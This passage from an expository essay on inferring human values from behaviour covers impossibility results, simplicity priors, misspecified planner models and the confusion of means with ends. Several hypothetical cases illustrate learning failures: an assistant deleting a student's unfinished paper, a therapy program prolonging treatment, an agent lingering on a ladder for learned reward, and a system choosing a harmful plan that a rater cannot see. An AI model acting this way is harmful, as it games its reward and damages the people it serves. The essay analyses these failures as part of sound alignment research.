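again up to a constant. The two sides disagree about the last term. Under the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis it is close to zero, because π\* consists of Alice's planner and reward function, and a short instruction can separate them. Armstrong expects it to be large, because π\* doesn't say which of her acts are mistakes.

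The formula also weakens the argument from long failure. Description length ignores computing time, so a short rule can be useless in practice. Given the policy π and the number K(π), a program can run every program of that length side by side until one of them prints the policy. These instructions are short, and if π takes a million bits, specifying K(π) adds only about 20 bits to them. If the hypothesis is true, following them and splitting the result in two would reveal what Alice wants, but nobody could ever finish the computation. The failure of philosophers and economists is therefore good evidence that no simple rule is quick to apply, but weak evidence about description length.

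So Kokotajlo is right that the conjecture remains unproved, and that the information argument works only if the last term is large. The hypothesis isn't well supported either. It requires the shortest program for a person's behaviour to divide where human judgement would divide it, but that program may mix wants, habits and reflexes wherever doing so saves a few bits.

### One pair among many

There may also be a great many pairs about as long as the intended one. One of Kokotajlo's critics argued that if there are N such pairs and each is equally likely to be the shortest, the intended pair has only a 1 in N chance. Kokotajlo replied that the search isn't random, because adding a pointless twist to a theory makes it longer, and a learner that prefers short theories will never settle on the longer version.

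This reply works against rivals that add something to the intended pair, but rivals that move something from one part of the pair to the other are harder to dismiss. Armstrong's *toy model of preference bias and extra information* has several of the second kind. In it, Alice bids for chocolate in an auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, so her best bid is exactly what the chocolate is worth to her. The auctioneer mentions either 60 or 0 and then announces milk chocolate, which he calls "sweet", or dark chocolate, which he calls "sour". For milk, Alice bids €50 after hearing 60 and €30 after hearing 0. For dark, she bids €40 and €20.

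Six accounts predict exactly these bids. In each, she values the chocolate she prefers at €40 and the other at €30, and every additional influence moves her bid by €10.

| What Alice likes | What sways her by mistake | Which unlabelled box to buy her |
|---|---|---|
| Milk | The number | Milk |
| Milk, and naming prices close to a number she has just heard | Nothing | Milk |
| Dark, and naming prices close to a number she has just heard | The words "sweet" and "sour" | Dark |
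| Dark | The number and the words | Dark |
| Dark, chocolate with a pleasant description, and naming prices close to a number she has just heard | Nothing | Dark |
| Dark, and chocolate with a pleasant description | The number | Dark |

Picking one account out of six takes log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits of information, which the bids can't supply. The code that moves a bid by €10 is much the same whether it belongs to the planner or to the reward function, and neither of the first two accounts is made by adding something to the other, so they should have nearly the same length.

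Letting Alice choose the number herself might seem to help distinguish the two accounts. If she enjoys naming prices close to the number, she would choose 0 so that she could enjoy bidding low. If she is merely swayed by numbers, she might choose her honest valuation, or pick any number because she thinks it is irrelevant. If she chooses her honest valuation, the enjoyment account needs an additional pleasure to explain the choice, which makes it look contrived.

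Armstrong replies that it looks contrived only to people, who take a lot for granted about how other people treat money and numbers. Most people find a story about the thunder god Thor simpler than Maxwell's equations because the human brain can already model minds, but a programmer would have to write that ability into code. Armstrong adds that treating people as fully rational will always be simpler than attributing to them a mixture of biases and preferences, however many experiments the learner runs.

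This last claim is too strong without Conjecture 9. The rational account grows each time it explains a new experiment with a new pleasure. The rational account that never needs such additions is the one that rewards Alice for following her policy. It contains the shortest program for that policy, so if that program is the intended pair, this account is slightly longer than the pair.

Kokotajlo suggests that people use simplicity to judge motives. For example, someone says he wants to help the poor, but he gives little, in public, and to ineffective causes. One could defend his sincerity with a separate excuse for each fact, but it is simpler to suppose that he wants his friends to think he cares. Many people would conclude that he doesn't care.

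Simplicity is useful here only because both explanations assume roughly the same competent planner. When the planner is fixed in advance, as in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), the only ambiguity left comes from moving reward between one step and the next.

### Charging for time

Kokotajlo has his own reason to distrust pure description length. The shortest program for Alice's policy might simulate a simple universe whose inhabitants have written her policy down, as in Christiano's argument about Solomonoff's prior. A finite brain can't do that much computing, so Kokotajlo thinks something like a speed prior would suit the problem better, though he isn't sure it would be enough.

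Armstrong pointed out that he and Mindermann had extended their result to measures that penalize computation time. Kokotajlo replied that the extension covers only half of the argument. It shows that degenerate pairs remain close to the minimum, but the intended pair could be the minimum under a speed prior even if it isn't under a simplicity prior. A third participant said the speed prior didn't make him feel much better.

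Kokotajlo's reply is correct, but a penalty on running time can also count against the intended pair. Suppose one program works out what Alice will do from what she wants, which takes 1,001,000 steps. Another looks up a stored habit in 1,000 steps but is 1,000 bits longer. If each doubling of the running time adds one bit to the penalty, as in a speed prior, the lookup program's time penalty is about 10 bits smaller, so its total of length and time penalty is still about 990 bits higher. If every step adds one bit, its total is 999,000 bits lower, and the favored program contains nothing about what Alice wants.

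### What a lead of ten bits is worth

Now suppose that Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true, and no compatible pair is shorter than the intended one, (ṗ, Ṙ). In a c-reasonable language, where the basic operations add at most c bits, its negation (−ṗ, −Ṙ) is still at most c bits longer. Therefore

0 ≤ K(−ṗ, −Ṙ) − K(ṗ, Ṙ) ≤ c,

and the odds in favour of the intended pair over its negation are somewhere between even and 2^c to 1. With c = 10, they are at most 1,024 to 1, and watching Alice can't raise them.

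Odds of 1,024 to 1 would be good enough for many decisions. If the intended pair gives a run a reward of 1 and the negated pair gives it −1, an assistant that weighs the two by their probabilities expects a reward of 1,023/1,025 ≈ 0.998, so it arranges the run. But each degenerate pair is also at most 10 bits longer than the intended pair, and there may be many other rivals. If 1,024 rivals are each 10 bits longer, together they are as probable as the intended pair.

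Changing the language can also easily reverse a ten-bit lead. The intended pair could then be the shortest in one language and its negation the shortest in another, so whether the hypothesis is true would depend on the choice of language.

Kokotajlo objected that this would make Occam's razor useless everywhere, because anyone can invert two parts of a theory so that the changes cancel out. Such inversions are harmless in physics. If physicists swapped the labels "positive" and "negative" on all electric charges and adjusted their formulas to match, every prediction would stay the same, and nobody would need the razor to choose between the two versions. But the sign of Alice's reward function matters, because an assistant that gets it wrong keeps her on the sofa.

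Reversing the sign of a reward function doesn't always require a planner as strange as one that picks the worst option. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house of kings and tens, which loses only if Bob holds the other two tens, and Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that Bob's hand is weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win big, and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact negatives in this situation, and Alice would be acting rationally under either one.

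Looking at the algorithm in her head could settle the matter, since one version estimates her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's behaviour. But the learner would first have to know which parts of the algorithm represent the cards and which represent Bob. Watching her play other games could also help, for example when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people who interpret such games already make a huge number of assumptions about one another.

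### What people say they want

A later contributor to the discussion proposed that an account of a person should also have to fit what the person says, including statements about their wants. For example, someone on the sofa might say that a more rational person would be out exercising. Such statements seem to rule out both an Alice who wants nothing and an Alice who always does what she wants. Physicists have no such statements to help them separate the universe's laws from its starting conditions. The contributor thought degenerate accounts might be right for a mind picked at random from all possible minds, but that a learner studying an alien from our own universe could use the alien's statements and knowledge of how the alien had evolved.

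Armstrong answered that a statement is an act, and that the learner has to decide whether the speaker is telling the truth. The formal result already covers speech, because a policy includes everything a person would say. The indifferent planner can produce Alice's complaint about the television as easily as her evening on the sofa. Under the greedy account, she complains because complaining is rewarding.

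This changes if the learner assumes that what people say about their wants is right nine times out of ten. When Alice says she would rather be running, the statement is nine times as likely if she wants to run as if she wants to avoid it, which gives log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits of evidence. Four independent statements give 12.7 bits, enough to overturn a 10-bit lead for the wrong sign. Without the assumption, the negated account can include an Alice who is wrong about her wants nine times out of ten. Her statements are then equally likely under both accounts, so they don't change the odds.

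Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative, because no observation of behaviour can supply it. In their draft, a contestant at a spelling bee has to spell "normative". He says "N... O... A...", then swears, calls himself an idiot and goes red. Most people would conclude that he wanted to spell the word correctly. A learner can conclude this too if it assumes that expressions of shame and regret are evidence about what someone wants. But it has to treat them only as evidence, because if it took the absence of shame as the goal, it might try to stop people from ever feeling embarrassed.

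How much a learner needs to assume depends on how much more complex the intended pair is than the simplest one. Armstrong says two bits of information would rule out the degenerate pairs, but he expects almost equally degenerate ones to replace them. He thinks a programmer who excluded all of these too would essentially have written the intended pair by hand. If Kokotajlo's hypothesis is true, the replacements are all more complex than the intended pair, so the programmer has far less to exclude.

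An assumption can be much shorter than the information it brings in. In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong suggests that an AI that already understood human concepts might need little more than an instruction to read a collection of psychology research and take it as roughly true. A commenter asked whether Armstrong, who understands human concepts himself, would expect to reach the right assumptions that way. He said no, but he expected to get much closer than other approaches would, and thought the result could perhaps be refined until it was correct.

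## How complex is human planning, and what does a wrong model of it cost?

Christiano reduces the task of learning values from behaviour to what he calls the easy goal inference problem. The problem is to work out roughly what a person wants, and express it in any reasonable form, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what that person would do after any sequence of observations. It is easy only in that it assumes away any shortage of data or computing power. Christiano considers it wide open, even for a person who makes simple decisions in a toy universe. Fitting the table can't be the test of a solution, because the degenerate planner-reward pairs fit it perfectly.

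The difficulty mostly disappears in narrow settings. A driver crossing town behaves almost rationally, and a learner can infer her destination with only a crude model of her errors. Christiano doubts that this approach would work for designing a city or running a company, because the consequences of those decisions aren't confined to a simple domain.

### Why better prediction leads only to imitation

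Machine learning usually improves a model by making its predictions more accurate. A perfectly accurate model of Alice does exactly what she would do, so if she tends to book trains that leave too soon after work, the model books them too. An assistant that is supposed to do better than Alice needs a model of her mistakes to determine which parts of her behaviour to drop. Christiano therefore treats modelling mistakes as the main part of the problem.

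Christiano also doubts that a model of human mistakes is any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour. Existing models mostly add random noise to rational choice, whereas real decisions come from a complicated mix of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. He thinks a principled account of what the brain is optimising would most likely identify reproductive success, which isn't the answer researchers are looking for. Cognitive science might also show that the question isn't well defined. One of his readers suggested that, in unclear cases, the system should protect the person's ability to choose, even if this satisfies fewer of her preferences.

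Description length partly supports Christiano's doubt. No planner-reward pair can be much shorter than the policy it produces, so for some small constant c,

K(p) ≥ K(π) − K(R) − c.

If Alice's policy takes a billion bits to describe and her reward function takes 200 million, her planner takes at least about 800 million. But the planner contains her knowledge and skill as well as her mistakes. A learner whose world-model already includes the streets, the opening hours and the timetable can reuse that knowledge, and describing Alice's particular mistakes could then take far fewer bits. Experiments have measured only small parts of this pattern of mistakes.

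### The noisy-rational planner

The usual substitute for a real human planner is the *noisy-rational* planner, also called Boltzmann-rational. It chooses better actions more often, but not always:

P(a | s) = e^(βQ(s, a)) / (sum over all actions b of e^(βQ(s, b))).

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect if she takes action a in situation s and acts perfectly afterwards. The number β measures how rational she is. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she gets closer to always choosing the best action. When β = 1 and she has two options whose Q values differ by 1, she picks the better one about 73% of the time.

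This planner works well when mistakes are random, because they cancel out over many observations, but mistakes that always go in the same direction add up. Suppose Alice wants to run every evening but is too tired on two evenings out of three and watches television instead. A learner assumes noisy rationality with β = 1 and compares two hypotheses, that running is worth 1 more to her than television and that it is worth 1 less. Every evening of television multiplies the odds in favour of television by e ≈ 2.72, and every run divides them by e. After ten runs and twenty evenings of television, the evidence favours television by e^10, or about 22,000 to 1. Even if a simplicity prior had given the correct hypothesis a ten-bit lead, the learner would now consider it about 21 times less likely than the wrong one.

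Adjusting β doesn't help the learner, because for every positive β, a noisy-rational person facing two options picks the better one more than half the time. The planner therefore can't represent someone who usually picks the worse one. At best, the learner can set β to zero and conclude that Alice's evenings reveal nothing about what she wants. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict every time this person smokes and still be wrong about what they value.

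Modelling human mistakes as a specific bias rather than as random noise helps only if the bias is the right one. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. A learner that attributes her behaviour to hyperbolic discounting instead might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant with that belief could delete the unfinished paper so that she can enjoy writing it again.

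### Hidden information and long plans

A planning model is *misspecified* if the true planner isn't among the ones it allows. Steinhardt and Evans point out that this can happen without any psychological bias, because the learner is wrong about what a person knows. If someone walks to a cafe that has already closed, a learner that assumes she knew the opening hours will infer that she wanted a walk. Similarly, someone who keeps forgetting his passwords may appear to like resetting them. What counts as an action can also be contentious. When a pilot in a video hits back at an attacker by reflex, the blow may reveal little about his values, but if software labels it as an ordinary action, the learner will treat it as evidence about them.

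Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a learner watching Alice put off a tedious task until the last of the nine days she had to finish it. A fully rational person would do it on the first day or not at all. After six days of waiting, a learner that assumed noisy rationality was very confident that finishing was worth less to Alice than the effort. When she finally did the work, this learner attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate of how much she cared about finishing returned close to its starting point. A learner that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never became confident that she didn't care.

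Long plans cause a different problem. Imagine that someone spends 99 days on a boring task in order to achieve an important goal on day 100. A learner that thinks she enjoys the task predicts her correctly 99% of the time. The correct explanation can easily do worse if the learner is hazy about how the task serves the goal. For example, let the hypothesis that she enjoys the task give each day of it a probability of 0.99, and give her success on the last day, when she stops, a probability of 0.01. Let the hypothesis about her goal give a probability of 0.9 to what she does on every one of the hundred days. The total cost in bits, adding up log₂(1/probability) over the days, is

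99 × log₂(1/0.99) + log₂(1/0.01) ≈ 8.1 for enjoying the task,

100 × log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 15.2 for pursuing the goal.

The wrong hypothesis leads by about 7 bits, or 140 to 1, before the learner accounts for length. It is probably also shorter, since it doesn't have to explain how the task leads to the goal.

One could object that the details of a student's reading would show she is working towards an exam, because she would read the chapters that will be on it. Steinhardt and Evans accept this as reasonable, but they note that in language modelling, programs that used only short runs of words for a long time predicted text better than programs built on grammatical trees. (Large language models, which also have no built-in trees, have since overtaken both.) The records may also omit the goal, since a website can log a student's reading every day for a year and never record the exam or the internship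 it led to.

### How long is the program for a plan?

A few experiments have tried to measure the structure of human planning directly. Correa, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation*, asked people to write their plans as programs. In the puzzle game Lightbot, participants had to guide a robot around a grid to switch on every light. They could use five basic instructions, such as "walk" and "turn left", and define up to four subroutines (sequences of instructions that a program can call by name).

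In one puzzle, a solution takes 18 actions. A subroutine for "walk three times and switch on the light", used three times, shortens the program to 13 instructions. With nine symbols to choose from (five actions and four subroutine calls), each instruction takes about 3.2 bits, so the subroutine reduces the program from roughly 57 bits to 41.

Correa and colleagues found that people favoured both short programs and plans with few actions. But neither preference can explain why participants preferred the 18-action solution, because the same puzzle has another 13-instruction solution that needs only 15 actions and uses its subroutine twice. Across the experiment, participants reused subroutines more than description length predicted, and the best predictions came from a model in which each use of a subroutine makes further uses more likely. So people compress their plans, but they don't simply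 minimise length. A learner that assumed they only minimised length would misread some of these choices, for instance by inferring that participants liked making the robot walk.

The planner that produces these programs for individual plans must be longer than they are, and part of its length is a person's stock of familiar routines. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) models people as choosing among routines as well as single steps. In its example, a taxi driver who knows the way to her workplace reaches the landmark next door by driving to work first. A learner that models only single steps has to attribute the detour to a liking for the streets along it.

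Cundy and Filan simulated such a driver on a grid of 25 cells, where each move lost the driver 1 point except in a few cells that carried no penalty. The learner had to infer which cells those were. After five journeys, a learner that allowed for routines, without knowing which ones the driver had, assigned the true reward function a probability of 0.55, while the standard noisy-rational learner assigned it less than 0.03. In a related test where the routines were known in advance, the standard learner's probability for the true reward function fell as it observed more journeys.

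They then turned to real players of Wikispeedia, a game in which people click links to get from one Wikipedia article to another. From the first few clicks, the program had to predict which of two equally distant articles the player was heading for. Adding routines raised its accuracy from 62% to 66%. The model fitted best when it assumed that players could reliably navigate to about 150 articles, such as "United States" and "Europe". That is a lot of know-how for a game whose rules fix the goal. But the list could be specified briefly, because Cundy and Filan took the articles that appeared most often in past games. A learner with access to that record needs only the number 150 and an instruction to pick the most frequent articles. As with a person's values, the length of a planner's description depends heavily on what the learner already has.

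The four-point gain is modest, and an earlier method that used hand-picked features of the text was still more accurate. Inference also needed much more computation, because the number of ways to split a series of clicks into routines grows exponentially with its length.

### Learning the planner from behaviour

Evans and colleagues asked people to judge the same behaviour that their program had analysed. For the agent that chose the donut store twice and the cafe once, 54% of 50 participants thought it preferred the cafe, close to the program's 0.59. In another experiment, 120 people who had earlier seen the agent choose the cafe rated explanations of its route. They rated temptation highest when the agent ended up at the donut store, and avoiding temptation highest when it took the long way round. These results are evidence that the program's inferences from behaviour roughly match people's,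 but they can't show that either set of inferences is correct. Evans and colleagues wanted future work to find a standard other than human judgement.

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid assuming a particular bias. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, taking a map and a reward function as input and producing a policy. The demonstrators were twelve simulated agents, some perfectly rational and others short-sighted, overconfident, prone to temptation or noisy. Each moved around random grids in which seven squares carried rewards. The learner had to infer the rewards from 8,000 demonstrations.

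The impossibility theorem meant that the learner needed a further assumption to separate the planner from the reward, and Shah and colleagues tested two. In one version, the learner was given the rewards behind 7,000 of the demonstrations, learned the planner from those, and applied it to the rest. In the other, it was given no rewards. It started with a network trained to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. They scored each inferred reward function by how much true reward a perfect planner earned when optimizing it, as a share of the maximum.

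| How the learner got its planner | Reward earned, average of all demonstrators | Reward earned, rational demonstrator | Actions predicted correctly, rational demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed perfect rationality | 67.0% | 87.3% | 61.3% |
| Assumed noisy rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% | 59.8% |
| Learned it from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% | 62.0% |
| Learned it with the rewards, starting near-rational | 86.4% | 88.5% | 63.6% |
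| Learned it with the rewards, no such start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The last row is a small example of the easy goal inference problem. Without the near-rational start, the learner predicted actions better than any other version, even on new maps, but its reward functions were almost useless to any other planner because the network and the rewards had adapted to each other.

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network was itself an imperfect planner. When Shah and colleagues replaced it with an exact calculation that assumed near-perfect rationality, the learner earned 98.1% with the rational demonstrator. It also earned between 87.5% and 98.9% with the biased demonstrators that had no added noise, even though it ignored their biases. In these grids, an agent that eventually reaches the best square reveals the main thing a learner needs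 to know, whatever route it takes. With a demonstrator that was only noisy, the same method earned just 8.7%. Which errors do the most harm therefore depends on the task, and most real situations leave much less room for error than a grid with seven rewards.

### When irrationality helps

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) found that an irrational person is often easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one, if the learner knows the person's planner. A rational person who prefers the cafe to the donut store always goes to the cafe, however strong her preference is. A noisy-rational person with β = 1 goes to the cafe 73% of the time if the difference in reward is 1 and 95% of the time if it is 3, so the learner can infer the strength of her preference from how often she goes to the donut store instead.

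Chan and colleagues took the equation that a perfect planner uses to value each state and altered one part at a time, producing agents with biases such as optimism, loss aversion and short-sightedness. They tested these agents in twenty random worlds with 64 possible reward functions each. With enough data, the learner did better with a biased agent than with a rational one for at least one setting of every type of bias except loss aversion.

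They also simulated a driver merging into traffic who had one of four reward functions, so the learner began with two bits of uncertainty. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, she merged in much the same way whatever she wanted, and her behaviour gave the learner only about 0.006 bits of information. With five steps of planning it gave 0.8 bits, and with three it gave a full bit. If the short-sighted driver cared enough about speed, she went off the road to overtake, which made her preference obvious.

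*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) finds that when people must choose between two actions without knowing the facts, greater uncertainty makes it easier to identify how they trade off two kinds of mistake. Someone who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is 20%, but not when it is 10%, thinks getting wet is between four and nine times as bad as carrying an umbrella needlessly. If every forecast were 0% or 100%, their choices would not reveal this ratio.

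All of this depends on having the right planner. When Chan and colleagues had the learner assume noisy rationality for agents with other biases, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. But an approximate model was often good enough. Learners that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength, or mistook one form of short-sightedness for another, usually did better than learners that assumed noisy rationality. If this holds for real people, a rough catalogue of biases could be enough, and it would take far fewer bits than an exact planner. Chan and colleagues used only simulated agents, because a real person's reward function isn't known and so can't be used to check the learner's answer.

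### When does a small error in the planner stay small?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that, in the worst case, improving a model of human planning may not improve the rewards inferred from it. They prove that when actions vary continuously, a model can be arbitrarily close to the true planner, in every situation and under every reward function, and still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

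In their example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. Her one quirk is that, if her reward function is of a certain kind, she is enormously more likely to pick a number within one tiny interval. The interval is so narrow that the quirk barely changes her overall behaviour, but the only choice in the data happens to fall inside it. A learner that knew about the quirk would treat this choice as overwhelming evidence for that kind of reward function, whereas one that doesn't know about it draws a quite different conclusion.

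Since the quirk has to coincide with the data, Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice. They also prove a reassuring result for planners that satisfy a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further can't make vanilla popular again. Let D be the average divergence between the real and assumed probabilities of her actions, in the situations she actually meets. Then

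expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D,

where c measures how sharply her behaviour responds to her rewards. Halving D halves the bound. But if her behaviour hardly changes when her rewards do, c is close to zero and the bound allows almost any error.

Their bound on D for short-sighted people can also be very loose. It equals

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)),

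where γ and γ′ are the assumed and real discount factors. With four actions, a largest reward of 1, γ = 0.99 and γ′ = 0.95, the bound is 640. If the learner gave every action a probability of at least 1%, D could never exceed ln 100 ≈ 4.6 anyway.

The experiments gave better results than these numbers suggest. In three small grids and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the reward error shrank steadily as the assumed planner approached the real one. Hong and colleagues also collected landings from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate these people and used it as the true policy. The learner's estimate of the landing pad's position improved as its model moved from near-perfect play towards this policy.

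*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) works out which errors about the human planner a learner can tolerate if the inferred reward function must have exactly the same best policies as the true one. A learner that assumes perfect rationality can tolerate none. A learner that assumes noisy rationality can tolerate a great deal, as long as the real person takes every action with some probability and takes the best action most often. Alice breaks this condition on her tired evenings, when she is more likely to choose the worse option. If the inferred reward function must also rank all the other policies correctly, the noisy-rational learner can tolerate only a wrong value of β. Likewise, a learner that assumes a third common planner, which maximises reward plus a bonus for random choices, can tolerate only a wrong size for the bonus.

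None of these planners works reliably with a wrong discount factor. As an earlier example showed, moving reward between one step and the next can leave a person's behaviour unchanged. Suppose Alice plans with a discount factor of 0.90, and her reward function gives her 900 points for stepping up to the cafe door and takes away 1,000 at the next step. For her, the two cancel, since 0.90 × 1,000 = 900. She behaves exactly like someone whose reward function includes neither amount, so the learner will infer the same rewards for both people. But an assistant that plans with 0.91 would count the later loss as 910, making the step to the door a net loss of 10 points under Alice's reward function but not under the other person's. No single inferred reward function can therefore be right for both people.

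Exact agreement is a demanding standard, so Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two functions rank every policy in the same order. They found that any error in the discount factor or in the model of how actions change the world, however slight, can produce a distance of about 0.5, which corresponds to nearly unrelated preferences.

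They also prove that if a planner responds continuously to changes in the reward function, a small error in the observed policy can lead to almost the largest possible error in the reward. This happens because people with opposite but very weak preferences act almost alike. If Alice runs on 50.1% of evenings and Beth on 49.9%, and both watch television on the rest, their policies are nearly identical, but their rewards rank the two activities in opposite orders. Requiring reward functions to contain large numbers doesn't help, because large numbers can cancel, as they did in the cafe door example.

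Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the squared difference between reward parameters. On that measure, Alice and Beth are very close even though they disagree. Multiplying a reward function by a thousand does not change how it ranks any options, yet the measure puts the result far from the original. Hong and colleagues also assumed that exactly one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true.

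The two sets of results are compatible. In the experiments of Hong and colleagues, the learner had to find only one number, such as the position of the landing pad, so it could not choose a reward function with huge cancelling terms. Skalse and Abate allow every reward function and ask for a guarantee that holds even for the worst one. They note that restricting the allowed functions might avoid some of their negative results, provided the true one is still allowed. A simplicity prior is a mild restriction of this kind. It would penalise the pointless 900 and 1,000 at the cafe door by perhaps a few dozen bits, enough to favour the plain reward function when both fit equally well. It would not help distinguish Alice from Beth, whose reward functions differ by a sign.

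### Mistaking means for ends

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a more recent paper, concerns an error that arises even if people judge perfectly. It starts with a woman who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them, but look for a healthier ice cream if she doesn't.

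Marklund and colleagues built a small example to show that a learner that confuses the two can produce the worst possible result. An agent waits in a common state, which gives no reward, until it gets the chance to move to an intermediate state. There it loses 1 point per step on the way to the goal. At the goal, it earns a large reward and returns to the common state.

Suppose the wait lasts 100 steps on average and the goal is worth 100 points. A full round then takes 102 steps and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose also that the learner mistakenly gives the intermediate state a reward of 5, because people are pleased to see the agent get there. By this estimate, a full round earns 105 points in 102 steps, or about 1.03 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step, so the agent stays there forever. Under the true reward function, it loses 1 point per step,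 the worst average any policy can achieve. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, this happens once the goal is valuable enough and the wait is long enough.

A common method of learning from human choices produces the confusion by itself. People compare two short clips of behaviour, and the learner assumes that they prefer the clip with more reward in it. Marklund and colleagues suppose instead that people also consider what is likely to happen next:

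score of a clip = rewards during the clip + value of the state where it ends.

The value of a state is the future reward expected from it under the best policy, compared with the average. If the clips are single steps from the same starting point and the data are unlimited, the learned reward function equals this value, apart from a constant, so the learner has entirely replaced reward with value. With longer clips, it learns a mixture of the two.

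The same behaviour appeared in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, in which an agent learned the video game Montezuma's Revenge from human feedback. The agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung because the learned reward function gave it reward for being close to success. Marklund and colleagues imagine a therapy program for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Therapists ask these patients to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. A program that learned to value the first minute for its own sake might repeat that exercise indefinitely, because a cured patient would stop coming.

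They concede that their exact definition of the confusion is probably too strict for real cases, where learned rewards won't be a neat mixture of reward and value. The problem also arises only in environments with a goal that the agent can't reach often and a promising intermediate state where it can linger.

How the learner records progress also matters. If it rewards the agent for a rise in value and penalizes it for a fall, as in the reward shifts that leave the best policy unchanged, an agent that stands still on the ladder gains nothing. It is also harmless to score each action by how far it falls short of the best one available, so that waiting on the ladder counts as a loss at every step. Knox and colleagues found in 2024 that a learner with exactly these scores would recommend the right policies, but agents trained on approximate scores performed poorly.

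## Does pointing at people avoid the need to model their planning?

If models of human planning are long and easy to get wrong, a learner might try to avoid them by adopting the pointer hypothesis "whatever Alice's behaviour shows that she wants". Its locator only has to find a record of what she did. But that record contains no rewards, so the extractor has to infer a reward function from her behaviour, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to that step just as it does to a learner that writes her values out.

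### What the extractor has to contain

Suppose Alice runs on Monday and watches television on Tuesday and Wednesday. The table compares what three extractors would output given this record and given a week in which she never ran.

| Extractor | Record: run, TV, TV | Record: TV, TV, TV |
|---|---|---|
| Trust every evening | She wants to run on Monday and watch TV on the other two | She wants TV every evening |
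| Trust Monday only | She wants to run every evening | She wants TV every evening |
| Reverse Monday | She wants TV every evening | She wants to run every evening |

Each extractor takes only a few lines of code, and nothing in the record favours one over another. Trusting every evening assumes that she plans perfectly. Trusting only Monday assumes that her planning fails when work has tired her out and that her tastes stay the same all week. Reversing Monday assumes that she picks the worse option when she is rested.

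In general, an extractor e has to undo what the planner p did. For every reward function R that it is supposed to recognise,

e(p(R)) = R.

Anyone who has a program for the planner can build an extractor from it. The extractor tries reward functions from shortest to longest, runs the planner on each, and returns the first one that reproduces the record. Its length is therefore at most K(p) + c. Preferring shorter reward functions helps only after somebody has supplied the planner. If that planner ignores Alice's wants on two evenings, many reward functions fit the record, and the shortest is probably the one that values running equally on all three. An extractor doesn't need a separate part labelled "planner", but to infer that Alice wants to run every evening, it has to discount what she did on Tuesday and Wednesday.

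A simplicity prior favours leaving out information about how people plan. In an earlier example, a pointer had a 300-bit locator and a 50,000-bit extractor. If an extractor that assumes every action is correct takes 500 bits, the pointer shrinks from 50,300 bits to 800, and the prior favours the shorter version by 49,500 bits. Observing Alice can't reduce this advantage, because both versions are compatible with whatever she does. The shortest pointer to her behaviour therefore leads to the policy-copying reward, under which an assistant reproduces her mistakes.

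In *The Pointers Problem*, Demski describes the usual hope for value learning, which is that the learner can split a person into a utility function, a set of beliefs and a model of irrationality, then combine the utility function with better beliefs and planning. Demski doubts that values and beliefs separate so cleanly. Even for a rational person, the theorems that derive a unique utility function from choices need far more choices than anyone makes. Leonard Savage's theorem, for example, uses preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states of the world. Ten states and five outcomes give 5^10, or about 9.8 million, assignments, and many of them make no sense, such as one that gives Alice a dry picnic in the state where it pours all day.

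### Asking people instead

A pointer to what people say or approve of needs only a very simple extractor. If Alice rates each plan, the extractor just reads her rating. Her judgement supplies the missing information about what counts as a mistake, but her ratings also include her errors of judgement.

John Wentworth is an AI alignment researcher whose 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem* prompted Demski's essay of the same name. He imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. The person would care about it, but the pictures don't show it, so it doesn't affect the ranking. If some pictures show mass graves, they probably come from news reports, so the AI may conclude that people want mass killings to stay out of the news.

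Searching through more options makes such errors more damaging. Suppose Alice would rate a million plans. She would correctly rate all but one between 0 and 10, but would give 11 to a harmful plan whose harm she can't see. If someone picks a plan at random, her error will almost never matter, but a system that looks for the highest rating will choose the harmful plan every time. A perfect model of Alice wouldn't help, because it would also give that plan 11.

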